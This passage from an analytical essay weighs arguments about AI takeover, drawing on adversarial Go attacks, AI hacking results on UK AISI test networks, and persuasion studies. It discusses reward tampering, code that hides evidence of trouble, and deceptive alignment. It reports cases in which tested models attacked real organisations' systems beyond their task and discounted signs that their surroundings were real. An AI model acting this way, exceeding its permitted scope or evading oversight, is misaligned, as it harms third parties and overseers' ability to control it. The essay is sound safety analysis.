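The total number of steps does not appear in this expression, so the game can go on indefinitely if the agent observes and acts quickly enough. Sensitivity helps the agent, because a deliberate nudge of 0.1 mm also grows to 2.5 mm in two bounces. Sometimes speed removes the need for forecasts. For example, a pendulum will balance upside down without any sensor if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough.

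The illustration gives the agent more control than real players have, since they cannot touch the ball while it is among the disks. The agent also has to notice each error while it is still small enough to correct, so slow or misleading feedback can make the method fail. If the agent loses contact with the system, errors start to grow again. In a society, other people are also trying to steer events, and they can undo what the agent has done or deliberately behave unpredictably.

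Critics of the argument from chaos add that it would imply that humans can't achieve much either, yet they do. In its simplest form, the argument is that achieving goals requires prediction, but much of the world is chaotic and nobody can predict chaotic systems for long, so a superintelligence could not outmanoeuvre humanity. To rescue the argument, a sceptic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure in the world, which is hard to do without also ruling out future human progress. The sceptic would also have to rule out every way of working around a chaotic system or making it more orderly.

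This refutes the claim that chaos makes a takeover impossible. It is a weaker objection to Barak and Edelman, who claim only that an AI would have no great advantage in long-range strategy over people with their own AI tools. Those people could also look for the remaining structure.

Heninger describes how professional pinball players avoid chaotic motion. They catch the ball with a flipper, aim for a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to the flippers, and repeat. Heninger still saw a ceiling on skill, because nobody can plan a strategy around unpredictable motion. Critics replied that a limit on predicting the ball puts no particular limit on the score. One pointed out that a player who cared only about the recorded score could also tamper with the machine.

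The critics have the stronger argument, because a takeover would be an outcome, like a pinball score, and an AI could pursue it by whatever route was most predictable. But pinball has a dependable route to scoring because its designers built in a ramp, and nobody has shown that a similarly dependable route to taking over a society exists.

### Weak players that beat strong ones

Early chess programs made up for poor strategy with good short-range tactics. They evaluated the long-term features of a position crudely, and strong players could slowly outmanoeuvre them. But they checked the next few moves thoroughly and never got tired, so they could beat most people by exploiting short-range oversights.

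In a stranger case, programs that are bad at the board game Go beat KataGo, a freely available program that plays it far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained these programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo.

Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves. Wang and colleagues instead trained each adversary against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo, using only the adversary's moves as training data so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The adversary could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to its weights. It started with random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

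Training the first adversary took 0.13 percent as much computing power as training KataGo. The adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, that is, without looking ahead. It lured KataGo into passing when the scoring rules for computer Go gave the adversary the win. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from making such early passes, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

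Repeating the attack on the repaired program produced a second adversary with a more serious trick. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

Training this adversary took about 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 97 percent of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games to the adversary, which searched only 600 per move.

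Human amateurs beat the adversary. Yet one of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the ring trick from its games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The trick worked even when the bot started with nine extra stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it recovered. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. One was to alternate attack and defence for nine rounds. The other was to build a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's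 type was to blame. New versions of the ring attack beat every defence at least some of the time:

| Program under attack | Defence | Attacker's win rate | Positions the program searched per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice on ring positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More practice on ring positions | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice on the newer attacks too | 56% | 65,536 |
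| Hardened KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| New Go program | Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

More search usually helps the defender, so win rates at different search levels are not directly comparable. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the attack on the December 2023 version won only 27 percent of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in that version, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. An adversary that exploited this weakness won 91 percent of games at 512 positions per move, but did worse against deeper search.

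The defences did make attacks harder. Against the version hardened over nine rounds, one new adversary won 81 percent of games at 512 positions with less than 5 percent of the defender's training compute, but it won only 4 percent at 4,096 positions. The defender needed little compute to learn to resist attacks it had already seen. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance seems to favour attackers, because a defender has to resist attacks that nobody has found yet. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make exploiting KataGo take too much compute to be practical.

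So a generally strong system can still lose to a specialist that is much weaker overall. This is good evidence for the reply to Barak and Edelman, but it also suggests that a hostile AI could be vulnerable. In these games, people with a weaker program beat the superhuman system. An AI that attempted a takeover might also have blind spots, and its opponents might find them first.

### What games leave out

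An adversary can lose any number of practice games and use up only computing time. Barak and Edelman observe that a learner in a game can return to an earlier position and try something else, which is impossible in the real world. They use this difference to explain why AI is hard to train over long horizons, but it applies equally to an attacker.

The ten-step plan shows how much it matters. Suppose the agent may retry each step as often as it likes, but each failure has a probability q of exposing it and ending the attempt for good. Each try succeeds with probability ½ and ends everything with probability q/2, so the agent eventually completes the step with probability 1/(1 + q). For ten steps the chance is

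1/(1 + q)¹⁰

If one failure in ten is fatal, the agent completes the plan 39 percent of the time. If half of them are fatal, it does so less than 2 percent of the time, and if all of them are, the chance is back to 1 in 1,024. Short-horizon skill is therefore worth much less where failures are conspicuous. (An agent that is better than a coin toss at each step has fewer failures to worry about.)

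KataGo was also an unusually passive target. The adversary trained against a frozen copy that did not learn from its losses, and the rules of Go stayed the same throughout. A human defender might repair the flaw, change the rules or disconnect the attacker.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Soares often compare AI's future advantage to its advantage in chess. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* objects to this comparison for a similar reason. According to the article, battles and elections are probably too complex for anyone to understand and control perfectly, though AI could help people win them. That seems a fair objection to the idea of a superhuman planner, but an agent that keeps correcting its course doesn't need perfect control.

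The Go results carry over better to targets that an attacker can practise on in private. Someone with a copy of a program can attack the copy as often as they like before attacking the real target, but they can't practise this way on a parliament because they can't get a copy of it.

### Whether a short-term system would seek control

An AI that is very good at short tasks and wants only to finish them has no reason to take over anything. Barak and Edelman expect most of AI's power to come from systems that have only short-term goals and so cannot aim at world conquest. The reply to them simply assumed a hostile AI.

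Barak and Edelman argue that training makes a system maximise its training objective, so a long-term goal will emerge consistently only if it is somehow tied to that objective. They imagine an AI programmer that is rewarded whenever its code passes a test and later writes the tests too. It could write one faulty test, accept a low reward for that task, and collect easy rewards on all the later ones. They think it would not, because its training rewarded each task separately rather than the total.

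They see the same thing in GPT-3, an early language model trained to predict the next word. If it wrote "blah" over and over, its first few predictions would be bad, but every later one would be easy. A system that maximised its total score over a long text might do this, but GPT-3 did not.

Christiano offered two ways in which long-term goals could arise anyway. Neither requires the AI to be better than people at long-range planning.

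The first begins with tampering. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software. The company can judge the code by reading it and asking for explanations, or by running it and seeing what happens in the first hour. Running it is often the better test, especially when the AI knows more than its supervisors, but this also rewards code that hides evidence of trouble, fakes user reports or manipulates users. Later the company discovers some of this, labels the incidents as bad behaviour and trains the AI on them. The AI may learn not to tamper at all, or it may learn to avoid only tampering that people would ever discover. In the second case it has acquired a long-term goal, because its goal now depends on whether people can find out next month or next year.

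Selection could produce the same result without any training on the incidents. If 95 percent of AI systems had short-term goals and tampered whenever it was to their advantage, while 5 percent had long-term goals and behaved well for now, a company that rejected every system it caught tampering would be left with the 5 percent. Christiano guessed "wildly" that tampering had a 40 percent chance of becoming a significant problem soon enough to matter, if developers kept using roughly the methods of 2022.

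Christiano's second mechanism is *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI behaves well during training to protect a different goal. An AI that acquires an arbitrary long-term goal during training will usually serve that goal best by scoring well, because a low score would lead the training process to change the goal. Very many long-term goals therefore produce good scores, but few short-term goals do, apart from the goal of scoring well. Behavioural tests can't easily distinguish an AI protecting a long-term goal from one that aims only to score well, because both do whatever the test rewards. Christiano called this mechanism speculative and estimated a chance of about 25 percent that it would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and resist simple fixes.

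Edelman answered both by arguing that tampering could lead to disaster only if companies ignored it or felt that competition left them no choice. He thought even a superhuman system would find it very hard to hide tampering almost every time, and that some of the damage would show. He also thought a misaligned AI would hurt the company using it much as dishonest employees or shoddy accounting do, and that companies take expensive steps to avoid those problems. Another commenter thought the harm would fall mostly on society, as with carbon emissions, and that companies would then train away the visible failures and declare the problem solved.

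Christiano agreed that tampering would hurt profits and annoy people. He worried that the quickest way to stop the annoyance would be more training against whatever people had caught, which is the step that can produce the long-term goal.

Edelman found deceptive alignment plausible but had several doubts. He thought developers might be able to discourage long-term goals directly if the part of the system that represents its goal is separate from the rest. He also expected a system with the intended short-term goal to score better than a deceptive one, because training can teach it good habits over many episodes, while a deceptive system has to work out within each episode how to score well. His main argument was that the deception would have to happen "extremely consistently" for his and Barak's conclusion to fail. If it happened only sometimes, people would still have powerful AI that worked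 for them.

Christiano accepted that inconsistent deception would be a much better situation. But people might not be able to tell the deceptive systems from the others, and might prefer the deceptive ones because they worked better.

Barak's remedy was to split the work between AIs, with one writing code and another testing it. Each would have its own measurable target, such as a faster website, that managers could understand without following the code. Christiano was fairly optimistic about this approach, but he compared it to people with no software experience supervising the engineers who build Amazon, when the engineers care only about looking good today. Much would depend on how much more skilled the AIs were than the people judging between them.

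Edelman's demand for consistency seems right as a defence of the essay, because the essay's conclusion fails only if people have *no* powerful AI they can rely on. It seems too strong as a test of the danger, because a takeover attempt needs just one capable system with a distant goal. That system would still face reliable systems of similar skill, and the outcome would depend on the balance between attackers and defenders. Christiano's percentages are guesses from 2022. The failures Barak reported in 2026 stayed close to the assigned task, so they look more like the early stage of Christiano's first mechanism than like his second.

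The two sides held similar views on the narrower question of whether short-horizon skill can serve a long-term goal. Christiano noted that language models learn a good deal about how the world develops over long periods, even though they are trained to predict the next word. He expected that developers could quickly adapt such systems to pursue long-term goals, or that the systems might start doing so on their own.

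### How much forecasting an exploit takes

An exploit works only if the target reacts as the attacker expects, so using one arguably involves forecasting. When the Go adversaries look ahead, for example, they use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's moves.

How well the adversary predicts its opponent's moves can decide the game. Wang and colleagues tested the passing trick against KataGo with a very shallow search of 8 positions per move. The adversary won 88 percent of games when it simulated KataGo's search exactly, but only 15 percent when it modelled KataGo as not searching at all. The ring adversary also did far worse against programs it had never trained on. It won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman, because it predicted their moves as if they were KataGo and was often wrong. Human players have had more success adapting the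 ring trick to several other programs.

Exploitation therefore still requires forecasting, but the forecasting is much easier. The adversary has to predict one opponent's replies on a small board, it gets the result within minutes, and it can repeat the experiment thousands of times. It gained nothing from searching more than 600 positions per move. It also only had to be right about how KataGo handles rings, and its losses to amateurs show that it could be wrong about most of Go. Barak and Edelman's argument for diminishing returns concerns predictions about many interacting people over years, so it has little bearing on predictions like these.

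People and organisations are harder to predict than software. A program usually reacts to the same input in the same way until somebody changes it, while a person who believed a story on Monday may doubt it on Tuesday. In an organisation, a clerk may approve a false request today and an auditor may ask about it three months later. The exploit requires the attacker to predict only the clerk's reaction, but dealing with the auditor requires either a longer forecast or another exploit when the time comes.

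## Exploiting software and computer networks

Hacking is the clearest case of short-horizon competence, because someone who tries to break into a computer usually learns within seconds whether the attempt worked. Attempts also take few resources, since the attacker can practise on a private copy of most software. A break-in can also be done in steps. Each password or machine that the intruder gains helps with the next one, so the intruder can start without knowing the whole route.

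A hacking job can still take days, but the forecast horizon stays short because the intruder only has to predict how the next machine will respond. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures the length of the job rather than the forecast horizon. It estimates how long human experts would need for the cybersecurity tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time within a limit of 2.5 million tokens. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the newer rate, the tasks would become almost six times as long in a year, compared with about 2.8 times at the earlier rate. Newer models then surpassed the projections.

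### Zero-days and n-days

A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, and so has had zero days to fix. An *n-day* is a flaw that the maker has already fixed, but some machines are still running the old version. An attacker has to discover a zero-day or get it from someone who did. Attackers don't have to discover an n-day, because the fix reveals that the flaw exists, but they do have to turn it into an exploit while some machines are still unpatched.

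In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could both find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Over a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of zero-days, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. Anthropic wrote in a technical post that the model could also exploit such flaws when a user directed it to.

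Anthropic held the model back from general release and offered it through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software before attackers could use them. When Anthropic published its results after weeks of searching, more than 99 percent of the flaws found were still unpatched, so it could discuss only the rest in public.

Anthropic's researchers had worried more about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws than its ability to find them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, explain that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and join those blocks into a complete chain. Many flaws do little harm alone, and software makers often count on an intruder needing several at once, so a model that can chain them makes minor flaws more dangerous. The same skill applies to n-days, which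 are flaws that others have already found.

### The institute's test networks

A real break-in may take dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that a model has to work through on its own. One, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them.

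Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI reported in April that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It also solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of information. No model had solved any exercises at that level before April 2025.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer can't easily build a model that is good at programming but bad at hacking. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview then finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and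 was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system.

Long chains of steps magnify small differences in skill. If the 32 steps were equally hard and any failure ended the attempt, a model would need to pass each step 96.3 percent of the time to finish 3 times in 10, and 98.4 percent of the time to finish 6 times in 10. On these assumptions, the later version could have doubled its success rate by cutting its failure rate per step from 3.7 to 1.6 percent. The real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry, but the effect helps explain why results on such tests can change so fast.

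AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to build. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate domains for the corporate, management and research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists protections including encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated protection on each machine and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

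In earlier ranges, the designers planted a route for the attacker to find, but they planted none in Zero Energy. The models' only objective was to gain administrative control of the research systems, and they received no advice on how to do it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

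AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that the two general-purpose OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy simulation. Both succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs and notes that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut one other GPT-6 Astra run short.

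| Test network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

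With 12 successes out of 12, we can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate under the same conditions is at least about 78 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run overall took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The models worked more like the feedback control in the pinball example than like a grandmaster making a deep plan. They formed hypotheses about how the protected services behaved, designed experiments to test them, combined what they had learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of original research in its earlier ranges. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73 million tokens, about 29 times the token budget AISI used for its doubling estimate, and much of that work was trying something and looking at the result.

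The jump from no successes to nothing but successes probably exaggerates the difference between the models, because a single network works like a single exam question. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, used a wider range of tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
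|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

On these tasks GPT-6 Astra's success rate was two to four and a half times as high, a large but less abrupt improvement. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the difficulty labels don't closely match what is hard for AI. The zeros in the last row are the clearest sign that some targets were still out of reach. In separate tests that require a model to carry out a whole attack and recover from its own mistakes, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 percent.

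### What the test conditions leave open

Zero Energy had automated protection, but no security team watched the network, and neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion. In terms of the ten-step plan, a failure had almost no chance of exposing the attacker and ending the attempt, which is the most favourable case for trial and error.

How much this matters depends on how good the defenders are. Suppose an attacker never fails at any of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, but a security team has a 5 percent chance of detecting and removing it at each step. The attacker then finishes about 19 percent of the time, or about 3 percent if the team's chance is 10 percent per step. The 5 and 10 percent figures are invented, and nobody has published measurements of the real rates for models of this class. A median run takes 15 hours, which gives a team plenty of time to notice something, though less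 if much of the run falls outside working hours.

A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. They could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, although they still had no login credentials. AISI describes this as starting from "assumed compromise". The result is therefore better evidence about what a model can do inside a network than about whether it can get in. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting from inside separately.

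OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off as well. OpenAI reported that with them on, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in tests where users try to trick it into giving forbidden help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The higher refusal rate greatly reduces what a criminal with an ordinary account could do. It is less relevant to takeover, where the worry is a model that pursues its own goal and has no user request to refuse. Only safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring and limits on its access, would still constrain it.

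Some other conditions made the test easier. The machines lacked security patches from September 2026 onwards, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation. But the network lacked things that often help intruders, such as employees to deceive and forgotten old machines. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC thinks the network may have been more secure than many real company networks. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because larger budgets, better tools or a human helper could improve on it (the phrase is quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*).

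Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. He also concluded that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. His assessment seems about right. The test did not pit an attacker against a defender, so it doesn't show which would win, but many organisations have no capable security team.

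Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model counts as "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing the second condition directly, and AISI considers its result consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

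### Break-ins during testing

Simulations leave some doubt about how well a model would perform against real organisations. In the summer of 2026, several models accidentally provided evidence about this.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the production systems of three organisations. It found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. According to TechSpot, the incidents covered six runs and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. In each case, the task was a capture-the-flag exercise in an environment run by Irregular. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration left it connected to the open internet, and it attacked real machines while looking for the flag.

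By September Anthropic had found a fourth case, and it published an assessment of all four. In one of them, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Anthropic also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

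AISI also had an incident while testing Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had given the model internet access deliberately, rather than through a misconfiguration. AISI wanted its agents to have the tools a real attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

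Other developers had similar incidents. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July, and that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent this. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a break-in by one of its models during testing. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google had confirmed a similar break-in by Gemini, which had entered the systems of three companies.

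These incidents show that AI models can break into some real organisations without a person directing the attack, but not how often they would succeed. Six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, is not a success rate, because most of the runs never involved an attack on an outside system. Nobody chose the victims to be typical either, so the models may simply have come across poorly protected machines.

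The four Claude cases are weak evidence of a motive to seize power. Anthropic had told the models to break into systems, and they broke into the wrong ones. A model gathering resources for a distant goal would have had good reason to hide its actions, and Anthropic found no sign of hiding. The simplest explanation is that the models were trying to finish the exercise and gave too little weight to signs that it was no longer an exercise.

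The people who gave the models false information may not bear all the blame. A human security tester who had been promised a simulation might also have carried on, but Anthropic found that the models discounted contrary evidence, and a faulty setup can't excuse AISI's incident. Still, recklessness is a different failure from scheming, and it fits Barak's observation that current models' failures stay close to the assigned task.

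The incidents are more worrying as evidence about oversight. Anthropic found its first three cases by searching old records, although the models had done nothing to avoid detection. A model that tried to hide would be harder to find. Even if it went undetected, it would need much more than access to a company's computers to control the company.

### Flaws in a shared foundation

Most vulnerabilities affect one product. If a browser has a flaw, its maker can write a fix, and the danger shrinks as users install it. But thousands of products depend on the same few cryptographic methods. Each method relies on a mathematical problem that, as far as anyone knows, would take an attacker too long to solve. If somebody finds a shortcut, the protection weakens in every product that uses the method, including those whose programmers made no mistakes.

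In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses of this kind in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses affect some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They have always existed because they lie in the underlying mathematics, so they resemble zero-days, except that they have no maker who could repair them.

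The two companies reported the weaknesses to the American government and restricted access to the details. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. The US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. Both descriptions can be correct, because the remedy is slow: nobody can patch the mathematics, so everyone who uses the weak methods has to replace them.

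The replacements are the existing "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the American standards agency. They were designed to resist future quantum computers, and they rely on different mathematics, which the new findings don't affect. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems to these standards several years from now, but have moved the deadline up to the first half of 2027, with critical systems moving earlier. Even these two technology companies, which know exactly what the weaknesses are and are hurrying, need months, so hospitals and local governments will probably need longer.

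Replacing an encryption method also doesn't protect messages already encrypted with it. Anyone who has stored copies could read them later if a practical attack on the old method appeared. Computers also commonly use digital signatures, another product of cryptography, to check that a software update really comes from its maker. A practical attack on those signatures would threaten the system that delivers fixes. The companies have not published which methods are weak or how weak they are, so the public can't yet tell whether either danger applies here.

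Barak and Edelman hoped that humans with short-term AI would use formally verified software much more. Verification would remove many ordinary flaws, but it gives limited protection against weak cryptography, because a proof that a program meets its specification normally assumes that its cryptography is secure. If that assumption is false, the program can meet its specification while an intruder reads its messages.

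The newer mathematics may have undiscovered weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that researchers found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affects any system in use, and HAWK was a proposal rather than a finished standard. Cryptographers come to trust a method because many people have tried and failed to break it, so it is better that researchers found HAWK's weakness before anyone depended on it.

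The two results also differ in how quickly anyone can check them. The attack on HAWK runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and anyone can see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES attack speeds up a calculation that would still take far too long to carry out, so checking it requires mathematical argument. A computer can verify a formal proof, but experts still have to check that it proves the right statement. AI has made progress in cryptography even though the field lacks some of the instant feedback that makes ordinary hacking so suitable for AI.

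Anthropic and OpenAI did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, but they made such discoveries independently within a few months of each other. This suggests that other developers will make them too once their models are good enough. Both companies point out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research. Keeping the details secret can delay an attack, but the delay helps only those who replace the old methods in time.

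## Exploiting people through persuasion and deception

Real organisations have employees who can be deceived, unlike AISI's hardest test network. An employee with the right authority can give away in a minute what an intruder might spend hours trying to steal. Each reply in a conversation also quickly shows a persuader whether the approach is working. But a persuader can't practise on a copy of the target, and a target who becomes suspicious can warn others.

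### Three kinds of influence

An AI could try to change someone's opinion, for example about whether AI companies need stricter supervision. It could try to get someone to act against their own interest, as when a guard knowingly risks prison to let an inmate escape. Or it could deceive someone about who is asking or why, as when a clerk pays a false invoice that seems to come from a regular supplier.

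Changing someone's opinion, persuading a guard to commit a crime and tricking a clerk into paying a false invoice take different skills. The first takes facts and arguments that the listener finds convincing. The guard already knows the facts and needs a motive strong enough to outweigh the fear of prison. Paying suppliers is already the clerk's job, so the deceiver only has to make the request look genuine and answer any questions consistently.

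A takeover could rely on deception even if AI never became good at persuading people to make sacrifices. An engineer might give a system more computing power because the instruction seemed to come from a manager, and a factory might fill an order from an apparently ordinary customer. Neither the engineer nor the factory's staff would have to support the AI's plan or know that it had one.

The three overlap in practice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, and treats deception as a special case. People can protect an interest only when they notice a threat to it, so the victim of an investment fraud also acts against their own interest, though they would refuse if they knew the truth.

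### The sceptics' case

Barak and Edelman support their doubts about social manipulation only by comparison with a dog that won't give up its bone and a child who won't give up a toy. The dog comparison seems weak to me, because a dog can't follow an argument, while an AI can talk to people in their own language about things they care about. The comparison also covers only cases where the target knows what it is losing. Owners who could never persuade a dog to give up a bone can still get it to swallow a pill by hiding the pill in its food.

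Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, make a more precise prediction. They predict only that AI will be no better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Narayanan and Kapoor also complain that tests of AI persuasion rarely measure whether an AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous. Their example is an earlier study, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. In some of its tests, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, with nothing at stake. In others they could give up a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither result necessarily shows that an AI could persuade someone to take a dangerous action. They leave open how much allowance to make for minor human limitations such as impatience, a question that has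 become important.

### Changing opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion, with 76,977 participants, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade could make it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions could add up to 27 percent. Tailoring messages to the individual mattered less.

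Increasing the size of the model had only a small effect. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the gain in persuasion at about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, a thousand times as much computing power would add less than five points. Barak and Edelman expected such diminishing returns, at least for size. The methods that did work made the models less accurate as they became more persuasive.

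Comparisons between AI and human persuaders gave mixed results for some time. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation to context. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes 600 short debates in which 900 people argued against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received basic facts about the person they were debating, such as age and political affiliation.

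With those facts, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement after the debate by 81 percent compared with an ordinary human opponent. Excluding ties, it was more persuasive than the human 64 percent of the time. Without the facts, its lead over humans was not statistically significant. The paper originally reported that having these facts made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew this claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The p-value was 0.07, not 0.04.

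The human opponents in those debates had no special skill. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much stronger ones: professional canvassers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

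Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. The table shows how far each group of humans moved them, compared with a chat on a neutral subject, and how much further AI moved them:

| Human persuaders | Effect (percentage points) | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
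| Best laypeople from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them, where they could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was not statistically significant, and no individual human in these experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

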